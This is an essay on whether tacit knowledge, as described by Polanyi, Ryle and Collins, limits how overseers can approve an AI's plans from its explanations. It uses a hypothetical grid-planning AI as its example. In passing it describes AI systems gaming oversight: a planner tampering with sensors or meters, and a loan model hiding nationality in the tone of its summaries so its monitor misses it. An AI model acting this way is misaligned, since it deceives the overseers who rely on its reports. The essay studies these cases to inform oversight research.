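# Tacit knowledge and inarticulable expertise as a limit on explaining AI plans

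## Approving a plan on the strength of its explanation

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully state. A nurse may see that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to say what she saw. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularized the term, summed it up by saying that we know more than we can tell. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have disagreed ever since about how much of expertise is tacit, and whether it can't be put into words or just hasn't been.

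Some proposals for overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) rely on explanation-based approval, in which an overseer examines the reasons given for a plan and approves it only if they are good. The overseer is a person together with any tools that person uses. The objection is that expert skill is largely tacit and a superhuman AI's skill may be even more so, so a plan that rests on it may have no explanation an overseer could check. If such an explanation is impossible in principle, no improvement in overseers will help. If it is only hard to produce or check, better tools or more time would reduce the problem, and the important question is by how much.

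### Judging a plan before its results are in

Suppose the operator of a national power grid asks an AI for a ten-year reorganisation plan that covers which plants to close, where to build lines and batteries, and in what order. Most of the plan looks sensible to the operator's engineers, but in year three it closes a busy substation that all of them would have left alone.

Overseers could carry out the plan and look at the grid in ten years, but by then a bad plan will have done its damage. An AI trained to achieve good measured results may also learn to produce the measurements without the results. In approval-based oversight, the overseer instead scores a proposed action before anyone knows how it turns out. The overseer may use the score to decide whether the action goes ahead, or the score may serve as the reward in training, as in the method tested in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues,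 2025).

An approver does not have to be as good a planner as the AI. David Lindner, who worked on that method at Google DeepMind, told Daniel Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one. He said he often recognises a great idea he would not have had. But the approver still has to see that the plan is good, and for the substation closure the engineers would presumably want to hear why.

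Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contains an early statement of the idea. Christiano considers calling an action good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed account of its merits, its drawbacks and the alternatives. He contrasts this with his judgement after a long and idealised process of reflection, which nobody can carry out, while people can already listen to explanations. However, the AI would have learned to make its explanations as compelling as possible, so the overseer would have to tell good actions from bad ones using material designed to persuade. Christiano therefore requires the explanations to cover the evidence against the plan as well as for it, and to teach any unfamiliar concepts they depend on.

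Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises this difficulty. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B with utility function U gives it the reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the direction of B's error, then A maximises U(y) by maximising B(y). But if A knows something about y that B does not, maximising B(y) may not maximise U(y), even if B is smarter than A. The grid engineers might be smarter than the AI in general and still lack what it learned from thirty years of load data.

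An explanation can convey such knowledge, but the AI needs a reason to provide one. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a scheme of Christiano's in which the agent outputs an action and an explanation. The agent's reward is the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out that when a good explanation would lower the evaluation, the agent can increase one part of its reward only by reducing the other.

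People already routinely approve AI plans, partly because approving every single action has become unworkable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, drafts a plan and waits for the developer. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about plan mode. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

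Reading a plan more closely may not be enough. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with AI agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Taking part in planning and execution helped them repair faulty plans, but it did not make their trust match how well the agent had done. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled the participants. These failures of attention and calibration occurred on tasks where a good explanation was available, so they are weak evidence about plans that have none, but they do show that an overseer's approval can be a poor guide to whether a plan is sound.

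### Four things an overseer might ask for

If someone asked the AI to account for the substation closure, it could give several very different kinds of answer, all of which people loosely call explanations.

The AI could predict the plan's consequences, such as the hours of blackout a year and the bill per household. A prediction can be excellent and come with no reasons. It can also be accurate about the wrong thing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted futures look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. On a power grid, the equivalent would be a plan that cuts recorded outages by changing what the meters record.

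Filan raised a related danger in his conversation with Lindner. An overseer might approve a crooked plan if they can foresee its good result but not how the plan achieves it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve the plan, and one who sees exactly how it works will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous case less likely than the other two, but agreed that it could arise if the overseer relied on something like a prediction market.

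Even with a flawless forecast, someone still has to decide whether to approve the plan. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that even if an agent predicts the outcome of a decision on a software project better than every engineer, the right to make that decision may belong to someone else. Similarly, someone who answers to the public should decide how many rural blackouts are acceptable in exchange for a lower national electricity bill.

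A justification consists of reasons that support the plan, whether or not they played any part in producing it. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a system that produces something close to this. They collected people's explanations of their own play in the video game Frogger and trained a model to turn a game-playing agent's internal states and actions into similar sentences. These sound like a player's reasons, but the training doesn't guarantee that the agent moved for those reasons.

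Human institutions routinely rely on justifications. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when a claims examiner denies a disability application, nobody can verify that the stated reasons reflect the thinking that led to the denial. A reviewer can still ask whether the reasons are good.

A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the answer, and an explanation can give sound reasons without doing this. In an experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide each case from its own summary. The data were artificial, and nationality determined the right answer. Ordinary training let the reward for the decision also shape the summary, and the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses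 of $61,113, the summary praised a very low debt-to-income ratio, while for an English teacher with identical figures it emphasised how little money was left over. The harsher summary was, if anything, more accurate, and a reader who checked its reasons would have found them sound, even though they hid the real cause of the decision, which was the applicant's nationality.

A certificate lets someone confirm a result without knowing how anyone found it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the standard example of a logical formula. An AI can show that the formula can come out true by giving a satisfying assignment, a choice of true or false for each variable, which anyone can plug in and check. Parts of the grid plan might have certificates. Given a proposed switching schedule, an engineer can calculate whether every line stays within its limits. The claim that the country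 will be better off for closing the substation has no obvious certificate. The same paper suggests that AI's advantage over people may lie less in computation than in having learned facts about the world that people have not. If so, the hard cases will often lack certificates.

An overseer who approves a plan based on its explanation needs at least a justification. If the overseer suspects that the stated reasons hide the real ones, they also need a faithful explanation. A certificate or a trusted prediction is an alternative to this kind of approval because it would let the overseer approve the plan without following any reasons.

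### The argument in four premises

Christiano asked whether there might be an "inherent gap" between what a system can conclude and what it can convincingly justify to someone else. Someone might think there is one because of tacit knowledge. A checkable step here is a claim or inference small enough for the overseer to judge reliably without trusting the AI.

1. Experts hold much of their competence in a form that they cannot state as reasons.
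2. Superhuman competence produced by training takes that form too, and to a greater degree.
3. What its possessor cannot state, nobody can state in checkable steps.
4. Approving a plan on its explanation requires such a statement.

Therefore, for some plans, explanation-based approval fails however good the overseer becomes.

Premise 1 is not strictly necessary. If some plans rest on the competence that premise 2 describes, the conclusion follows from premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 is meant to make premise 2 believable by analogy with people, and the analogy could fail in either direction. Premise 1 is also a stronger claim than it may look, because it is about knowledge that its holder cannot state even when asked and willing. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed complained of constraints that existed only "in someone's head", but that person could presumably have written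 them down, so those constraints would not count.

Premise 2 concerns what the machine itself can state. People often cite Alan Turing in support of something like it, but the remark of his that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes is about what the teacher knows. Turing said that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it. Christiano's essay offers two comparisons, a brilliant expert who struggles to explain her reasoning to a layperson and a four-year-old who struggles to explain his to anyone. A better listener would reduce the expert's difficulty, because it depends on the gap between speaker and listener, but would not reduce the child's. Premise 2 likens the AI to the child, at least for its best skills.

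Premise 3 moves from the claim that the possessor of tacit knowledge cannot articulate it to the claim that nobody can. It therefore rules out both self-reports, in which an expert or a model says how it reached its own answer, and outside articulations, in which someone else works out a statement of the same knowledge from behaviour or from the system's internals. A defender of the premise has to show more than that experts and models report badly on themselves. Even if nobody can describe how the AI arrived at the substation closure, an engineer might still find independent reasons for it. In that case, the argument succeeds only if premise 4 requires an account of how the AI reached its plan.

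On premise 4, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written output without comprehension is "meaningless". They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. But they don't require those people to understand a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour better than the industry as a whole does. The developers in the Waypoint interviews were less strict still and accepted plans they only half understood. They often did so because they could undo the work or inspect it later, but ten years of grid construction can't be undone.

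### What "cannot be explained" might mean

All this turns on the word "cannot", which has at least four meanings here.

The strongest form of this limit is logical impossibility, meaning that no statement of the required kind exists in any language, for any reader. This is hard to establish, because the computation that produced the grid plan is a finite list of arithmetic operations that someone could in principle write out in full. However, billions of correct multiplications may not amount to a reason for closing a substation.

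A weaker meaning is that no human could follow the explanation even with unlimited time. The steps might exist, but some could depend on concepts that human minds cannot form, or on keeping more in mind at once than any human can. Christiano guessed that "alien minds" would be a bigger problem than large gaps in ability, and his worry would be most serious under this meaning.

In other cases, an explanation exists and people could follow it, but producing and checking it would take so long that an operator who insisted on it would lose out to one who did not. This can happen even when the plan uses only familiar concepts. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. When Felder and colleagues gave sixteen developers a better tool for reviewing plans, the developers reported more control but also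 spent longer reviewing.

Last, "cannot" may only mean "cannot yet". Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, write that an AI system's behaviour is not "legible (yet)" from its code and tuned parameters. The "yet" implies that better instruments might make it legible.

The conclusion includes the phrase "however good the overseer becomes", so it relies on one of the two stronger meanings. Much of the evidence offered for the premises concerns what an expert failed to say in an interview or what today's tools fail to find in a model, and on its face this supports only the two weaker meanings. Anyone defending the argument has to keep to one meaning throughout or show how evidence of difficulty becomes evidence of impossibility.

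## Polanyi and Ryle on knowing more than one can say

Most of the philosophical support for premise 1, that experts cannot state much of their competence as reasons, comes from Michael Polanyi and Gilbert Ryle. Polanyi set out his theory of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. He thought that someone could always explain a skill, at least in principle, though readers sometimes take both him and Polanyi to have shown that nobody can. Polanyi's position is more complicated than that.

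### From the parts to the whole

Polanyi's account of tacit knowing starts from perception. When people move a hand in front of their eyes, its apparent size, shape and colour keep changing, yet they see one unchanging hand. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, attributes this to clues they use without attending to them, such as the contraction of their eye muscles and things at the edge of their vision. He calls their awareness of the clues subsidiary and their awareness of the hand focal. Tacit knowing, in his sense, means attending from subsidiary particulars to the focal whole they make up or point to.

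Skilled action has the same structure. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, repeats one of Polanyi's favourite examples, driving in a nail. The carpenter watches the nail and uses the feeling of the hammer in his palm to guide his blows, without attending to that feeling.

Recognising a face is Polanyi's best-known case. People can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how, and any description they give will fit a great many strangers. Polanyi (1962) mentions in *Tacit Knowing* that the British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but that the likeness served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking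 about. Polanyi thought that trained experts recognise things in the same way. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to them until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked. The experiment is good evidence that people can have knowledge they are unable to report, although the experimenters could have listed the syllables because they had chosen them.

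Polanyi had an explanation for why people find it difficult to report what they know. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Anyone who says the word "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of their lips will find that it stops meaning anything. For Polanyi, the meaning of a particular is its bearing on the whole, and people cannot rely on that bearing while attending only to the particular. When the pianist concentrates on his finger movements, they no longer bear on the music, and he recovers by turning his attention back to the piece.

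This limits what performers can say while performing. It doesn't stop them or anyone watching from working out the particulars at another time. Polanyi thought that taking a performance apart and putting it back together could deepen a person's understanding of it. An overseer reads a grid plan after the AI has finished writing it, so the pianist's paralysis is no obstacle to explaining the plan.

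Tsoukas contrasts tacit integration with mathematical proof in a way that is more troubling for explanation-based approval. Someone reading a proof can go from the premises to the conclusion and back, checking each statement and its links to its neighbours, but tacit integration can't be retraced like this. If an AI came to favour closing the substation the way a doctor sees a disease in a patient, there may have been no intermediate conclusions for an engineer to check. That would rule out a faithful explanation in checkable steps, though not a justification.

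### The rule for balancing a bicycle

Cyclists keep their balance by a method that most of them could not describe. Polanyi described it for them. A rider who starts to tip to one side should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance a:

r ∝ v² / a

For small angles, elementary mechanics gives r = v² / (g·a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is in radians. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second and leaning 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius falls to about 7 metres.

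Nobody learns to ride from this formula. To use it as an instruction, a rider would have to measure the lean and the speed, calculate the radius, convert it into an angle of the handlebars and then into movements of the arms and trunk, and repeat all this quickly enough to stay upright. The formula covers only one of these steps. Someone could write rules for the other steps, but the rider would have to apply those in time too. Tsoukas adds that the rule leaves out many other particulars that affect the ride and that the cyclist doesn't know either. Cyclists also don't need a settled theory of how a bicycle stays upright. *The stability of the bicycle*, published in Physics Today, describes disagreement over whether the gyroscopic forces on a light front wheel are strong enough to matter, and an attempt to build an unrideable bicycle.

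The example shows that a person can have a correct statement of what a skilled performer does and still lack the skill. But an overseer doesn't need the skill, because premise 4 requires only checking. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle could film a cyclist, measure the speed, the lean and the curve, and see whether they fit the formula. So the rule could be a good check even though it is a poor instruction for riding.

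Polanyi's discussion of anatomy in *Personal Knowledge* comes closer to the overseer's problem, because it concerns understanding rather than bodily movement. An experienced surgeon knows how the organs fit together in three dimensions, and Polanyi called this knowledge ineffable. He imagined a map of the body made of a thousand thin cross-sections. Someone who knew only these would have data that fully determine the position of every organ but, he said, still would not know how the organs are arranged. He thought that this takes an act of imagination, which no diagram can supply.

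Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, finds this surprising. If the slices and information about how they fit together determine the arrangement, it is hard to see why they don't count as an explicit statement of what the surgeon knows. Polanyi would have to answer that the reader still has to put the slices together. That is a real burden, like the trouble with writing out every multiplication behind the grid plan. But medical students do learn to do this, and software can now assemble scans into a model they can rotate on a screen. In this case, at least, the difficulty was one of degree, and better tools have reduced it.

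### A modest claim and a strong one

Polanyi made two claims that are easy to confuse. The modest one is that people know some things that they do not state, and often could not state if asked. This claim is well supported, and it is compatible with someone finding the missing statement later, as Polanyi accepted. He wrote that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its elements, can identify some of the muscular acts involved. He denied that this refuted him, since people could already perform those acts without being able to say what they were. He also thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has practised all the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

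The strong claim is that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, so nobody could ever state anything completely. In Polanyi's words, "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." Words and formulas are useful only to someone who understands them, and for Polanyi understanding a word is itself a case of attending from one thing, its sound, to another, its meaning. Someone who has never seen a car can memorise a driving manual but must still work out which parts of the car it refers to. Tsoukas makes the same point about maps. A traveller has to match the map to the streets, and any written instructions for doing so would also have to be interpreted.

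Unlike the modest claim, the strong claim would establish a logical impossibility if true, but Polanyi's support for it is uneven. He argues partly that recognising anything depends on features the person is not attending to. He says he can pick out his own macintosh from twenty others without being able to say clearly how. Thornton doubts that this holds in general. A person may recognise a colour without relying on anything else, and when Polanyi needed hidden clues for such cases, he appealed to awareness of traces in the brain, which Thornton considers implausible. The owner of the macintosh may also be attending to what distinguishes it, such as the way the sleeve meets the shoulder, and simply lack the words to describe it, which a tailor could teach him.

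Polanyi's wide use of "tacit" doesn't help. Thornton quotes a sympathetic scholar who lists nine kinds of thing the term covers, including bodily processes, moods, background beliefs and grammar. The argument that a rule always needs someone to apply it, which Ryle stated most clearly, is much more convincing than the argument from recognition.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's target was a view he called intellectualism, according to which an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some proposition about how to act. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that this leads to an infinite regress. In steps:

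1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule about how to act.
2. Considering a rule is something that people can itself do intelligently or stupidly. They may choose a rule that doesn't suit the situation, or fail to see how to apply one that does.
3. So, by step 1, considering a rule intelligently requires first considering another rule, about how to choose and apply rules.
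4. Considering that rule intelligently requires yet another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle compared this to everyone having to borrow their money, which would be impossible if nobody had any to lend. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that following an instruction manual takes skills, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver, and that if every skill needed its own instructions, the series of manuals would never end.

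One of Ryle's examples concerns what an explanation can do for the person who receives it. A clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position.

The other example, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, is about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding statements forever, but the pupil lacks the ability to reason from one statement to another, and no further statement will supply it. An overseer who reads an AI's explanation needs the same ability at every step. Splitting a long argument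 into smaller steps helps only if the overseer can see that each one follows.

Ryle still thought that skill could be explained. He wrote that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed and to state the reasons for their actions. People who know how to fish, cook or reason can extract principles from what they do, as Izaak Walton did for fishing and Aristotle for argument. In the same lecture, Ryle also said that experts in subjects such as mathematics and tactics "cannot tell us what they know". The two remarks are consistent if telling means passing on the skill itself. A list of reasons doesn't make the listener a chess player, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to know why a move was good.

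Ryle gave little argument for his optimism. He called it a tautology that there is method in a clever person's cleverness, but this doesn't guarantee that the method will be short or that anyone else could follow it. Still, he rejected premise 3, which holds that nobody can state what the possessor cannot, so it is a mistake to cite him in support of it.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

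Ryle's distinction was the standard view for about half a century. Stanley and Williamson then argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. If they are right, it may seem that experts' know-how is knowledge of facts, which they ought to be able to state.

Part of the case for their view is linguistic. Knowing where the piano is, or who can play it, means knowing a true answer to a question. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" looks like the same kind of sentence, so she should count as knowing an answer to the question of how she could ride one. One answer is enough, just as a person who knows a single recipe knows how to make pasta. According to *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Stanley and Williamson hold that the sentence is true if and only if Hannah knows of some way w that she could ride a bicycle in that way, and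 grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

They reply to the regress by denying that people have to consider a fact before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* cites the philosopher Carl Ginet's example of someone who automatically turns the knob and pushes the door as she leaves a room. She uses her knowledge that this will open the door without putting it to herself in words. On this reading, Ryle refuted the idea that people consult rules before they act, but did not show that skill involves no knowledge of facts.

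Stanley and Williamson include a practical mode of presentation to deal with an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, so he now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson would say that he knows by observation the same fact that a swimmer knows practically.

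Critics suspect that this account is circular. If knowing a fact practically just means knowing it the way a skilled person does, the account uses knowledge-how to explain knowledge-how. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes doesn't adequately solve the problem. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, goes further and finds no reason to take the proposal seriously. Others object that it relies too heavily on English. Russian, for instance, has a verb for knowing how to do something that never introduces a question or a "that" clause. Defenders have replied to most of these objections. One repair compares a practical mode of presentation to a computer program that breaks a task into operations its user can already carry out, so anyone who represents the task this way can do it. The dispute is still open, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how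 to*, describes newer theories on both sides.

Whether Ryle or Stanley and Williamson are right matters less to an overseer than one might expect, because neither answer settles whether an expert's knowledge can go into an explanation that another person could check. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the swimmer knows a fact of the form "this is a way for me to swim", but she may be no better at putting "this" into words than Ryle's experts were. If Ryle is right, someone may still be able to state the reasons for her success.

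The debate does offer one useful example, a ski instructor who knows how a stunt works but cannot do it. Opponents of Stanley and Williamson say she knows how one does the stunt in general, but not how to do it herself. An overseer needs only the instructor's kind of knowledge, which for the engineers means understanding how closing the substation would help the grid.

### Articulation by demonstration

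In their book *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Thornton and Neil Gascoigne hold that tacit knowledge is practical and tied to its context, and that nobody can codify it in words that make sense outside that context. But they think it has a definite content, which a practitioner can convey by demonstration. Meek (2013), in a review also titled *Tacit Knowledge*, sums up the form of such a demonstration as "do this, here, now". Thornton mentions Polynesian sailors who could cross two or three hundred miles of open sea but could not put their skill into words on dry land. At sea, they could presumably have pointed to a swell and told an apprentice to steer by it. Gascoigne and Thornton count this as articulating the skill, although the words would mean little without the swell.

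Thornton uses an example from Wittgenstein to show how a demonstration can fail. A teacher shows a pupil how to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that he is going on in the same way. He could also misunderstand any further explanation. Thornton concludes that explanations and demonstrations are explicit only for people who already share enough of the practice to see what the teacher means. Polanyi thought that this gap counted against calling a demonstration "telling" at all. A teacher who points at examples relies on the pupil's intelligent effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell him.

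*Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014), a review of the book, argues that it excludes most of Polanyi's examples and largely redefines terms. Meek, who writes from Polanyi's side, thinks Gascoigne and Thornton reverse his view by treating explicit knowledge as the ideal and trying to make tacit knowledge respectable by its standards. Polanyi held that explicit statements with no tacit basis would not be knowledge at all.

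Whether or not this reading of Polanyi is right, an overseer can ask an AI for a demonstration. The AI could show the engineers load curves from particular winter evenings and point out the pattern that makes the substation less important than it looks. To test whether they had grasped the pattern, the engineers could predict the load on evenings the AI had not shown them and compare their predictions with the records. Without that comparison, they might only be learning to agree with the AI. No such records exist for the ten-year plan as a whole. The engineers could watch a simulation of it, but they would have to trust the simulation.

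### What follows for approval

If Polanyi's strong claim is true, no explanation of the substation closure could be complete, because the engineers would always have to supply some understanding of their own, such as how to read a load chart or what counts as a normal winter. But the same is true of an explanation for replacing a corroded transformer, which the same engineers might approve in an afternoon. It is even true of a certificate, since somebody has to recognise that the formula on the page is the one that matters and that the check came out right. If this reliance on tacit understanding prevented people from approving a plan based on an explanation, it would do so for every plan people have explained. The strong claim therefore gives no reason to single out superhuman plans.

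It also doesn't show that checkable steps are impossible. The overseer can use tacit skill to judge a step, and the engineers' judgement is reliable partly because they have a trained eye for a load chart.

The modest claim does distinguish between cases, since people can explain some of their decisions much better than others. But the evidence for it concerns what performers fail to say, and in the syllable experiment someone else could have said what the performers did not.

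The argument from Polanyi to the conclusion about AI needs a more specific premise, that some superhuman plans depend on tacit understanding that human overseers lack and could never acquire. Overseers could plausibly lack such understanding. Explanations between people work because speaker and listener already share most of what goes unsaid, and an AI trained on thirty years of load data may share much less with the engineers than they share with each other. But neither Polanyi nor Ryle argues that overseers could never acquire the missing understanding. Both thought that pupils regularly learn, through practice and correction, what no teacher could put into words.

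## Different reasons why a skill may resist explanation

Polanyi used one term for the cyclist's balance, the surgeon's grasp of anatomy and the reader's understanding of a word. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) argues that this conflates several kinds of knowledge, which he sorts by what stops people from making them explicit. The type of obstacle matters to an overseer who approves AI plans based on explanations. If asking a better question would remove the obstacle, it doesn't show that this kind of approval will fail however good the overseer becomes.

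### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The device was small, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had copied this "TEA laser" or were trying to. Several people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

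Secrecy was part of the reason the skill went unexplained. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Some hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and they admitted this only after detailed technical questioning.

The builders also left things out because they didn't know those things mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes the wire that ran from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laser copied the frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, some without knowing what it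 was for. One builder knew the wire had to be short, but his idea of short was still too long. Collins reports that physicists later worked out the theory and could specify that the wire had to be eight inches or less.

Some of what the experts passed on was unnecessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossibly difficult. Another group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

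The study shows how hard it is to pass on the ability to build something, but an overseer only needs to be able to tell whether it works. Anyone could see that a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins told Physics Today that he ran into difficulty when he turned to gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists were still arguing about whether a good detector ought to be detecting anything. The grid operator's engineers are in the same position with the substation closure, because they have no similarly obvious test of whether the plan works.

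### Three kinds of tacit knowledge and eight kinds of "cannot"

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins classes much of what the laser builders lacked as relational tacit knowledge, which people could tell each other but don't, for no deep reason. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear. Any single piece of this knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once, because there will always be secrets, speakers who misjudge what their listeners need, and facts whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

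Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body and brain. Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle is useless to a cyclist on Earth because human reactions are too slow to apply it. Collins imagines riding instead on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where the bicycle would tip over so slowly that the rider could look up the rule in a booklet and adjust the handlebars. Scientists can state the rule, and a fast enough machine could use it on Earth.

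Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Someone who follows the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street" has to know what counts as too close, how this changes with the circumstances, and how to recognise those circumstances. Nobody can list all the further rules this requires. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in the society itself and regards individuals as parasites on it. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects this view and argues that a fully social account of how people understand each other explains the same facts without a collective. On either view, an outsider would have to spend time among the people concerned to acquire this knowledge.

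Collins distinguished eight meanings of "cannot" in the claim that some knowledge "cannot be made explicit". The strongest are logical impossibility and conflict with a law of nature, such as travelling faster than light. Next come tasks that would take more resources than the universe contains, like storing every possible chess game, and tasks that would take more than anyone could provide. Some tasks require a principle that nobody can yet foresee, while others need only more skill in applying known principles. There are also bodily limits, like the one that prevents people from running a two-minute mile. The weakest "cannot" is circumstance, as when someone can't tell you something because it is a secret.

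Relational knowledge, at least when taken one piece at a time, goes unexplained because of circumstance, and somatic knowledge because of bodily limits. Collins says only that people can't make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present knowledge won't achieve it. He adds that some genius may manage it tomorrow. He sets logical impossibility aside and doesn't claim to have shown that a law of nature forbids anything. His classification therefore doesn't directly support the strong meanings of "cannot" that the argument against explanation-based approval needs.

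A claim that something is impossible may also become outdated quickly if it depends on what people can foresee. In 2010, Collins wrote that a neural network could do no more than the equivalent of Pavlov's dog. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he grants that newer networks handle language startlingly better and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, though he complains that ChatGPT fabricates as fluently as it states facts.

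Applying Collins's more optimistic verdicts to AI raises two problems. The first is that he counts knowledge as explicable in any of four senses: a longer statement would convey it, changing the form of a statement would make it usable, a machine could mimic the skill, or scientists could explain it. The machine sense doesn't help an overseer, because the grid AI is already a machine that plans grids, and the engineers don't understand its plans any better as a result.

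In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) objects that Collins describes tasks when he should be describing knowledge. It would be odd if a cyclist's knowledge became less tacit because someone elsewhere had programmed a robot to ride. This objection seems right, and it matters when an overseer needs a faithful explanation and not just a justification, because a correct account of the task may not describe how this performer does it.

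*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) criticizes Collins from the opposite direction, arguing that a skill like cycling is tacit because of its structure and could not be written down even with faster brains or better recording tools. This is hard to maintain for software, whether or not it is true of cyclists, because a neural network's skill is already written down, though not as reasons. Collins points out that a neural network on an ordinary computer consists of 0s and 1s, which anyone can copy to a second computer that will then behave identically.

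### Six reasons

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge are too coarse for an overseer. Relational knowledge, for example, includes both secrets and facts that nobody has noticed, but paying people to talk would reveal only the secrets. In *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, Soler and Zwart (2015) recommend specifying for whom and when knowledge is tacit or explicable and, if it is explicable, in which sense. In that spirit, the classification below pairs each obstacle with what would remove it. The machine examples are hypothetical except for the first, which simplifies a real kind of network.

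| Reason | Human example | Machine example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder has no access to the process | A touch typist who can't say where the letters are | A network that pronounces written words and outputs only sounds | Another observer |
| The listener lacks the concepts | Rules for differential equations, told to someone who knows no mathematics | A load forecast that sorts customers into groups engineers have no name for | Teaching |
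| The content has no short description | A warehouseman's knowledge of where everything is | A load forecast that adds up 50,000 small corrections | More time |
| Words suit it badly | The right amount of grease on a thread | A hairline crack that an AI spots in a photograph of an insulator | Another medium |
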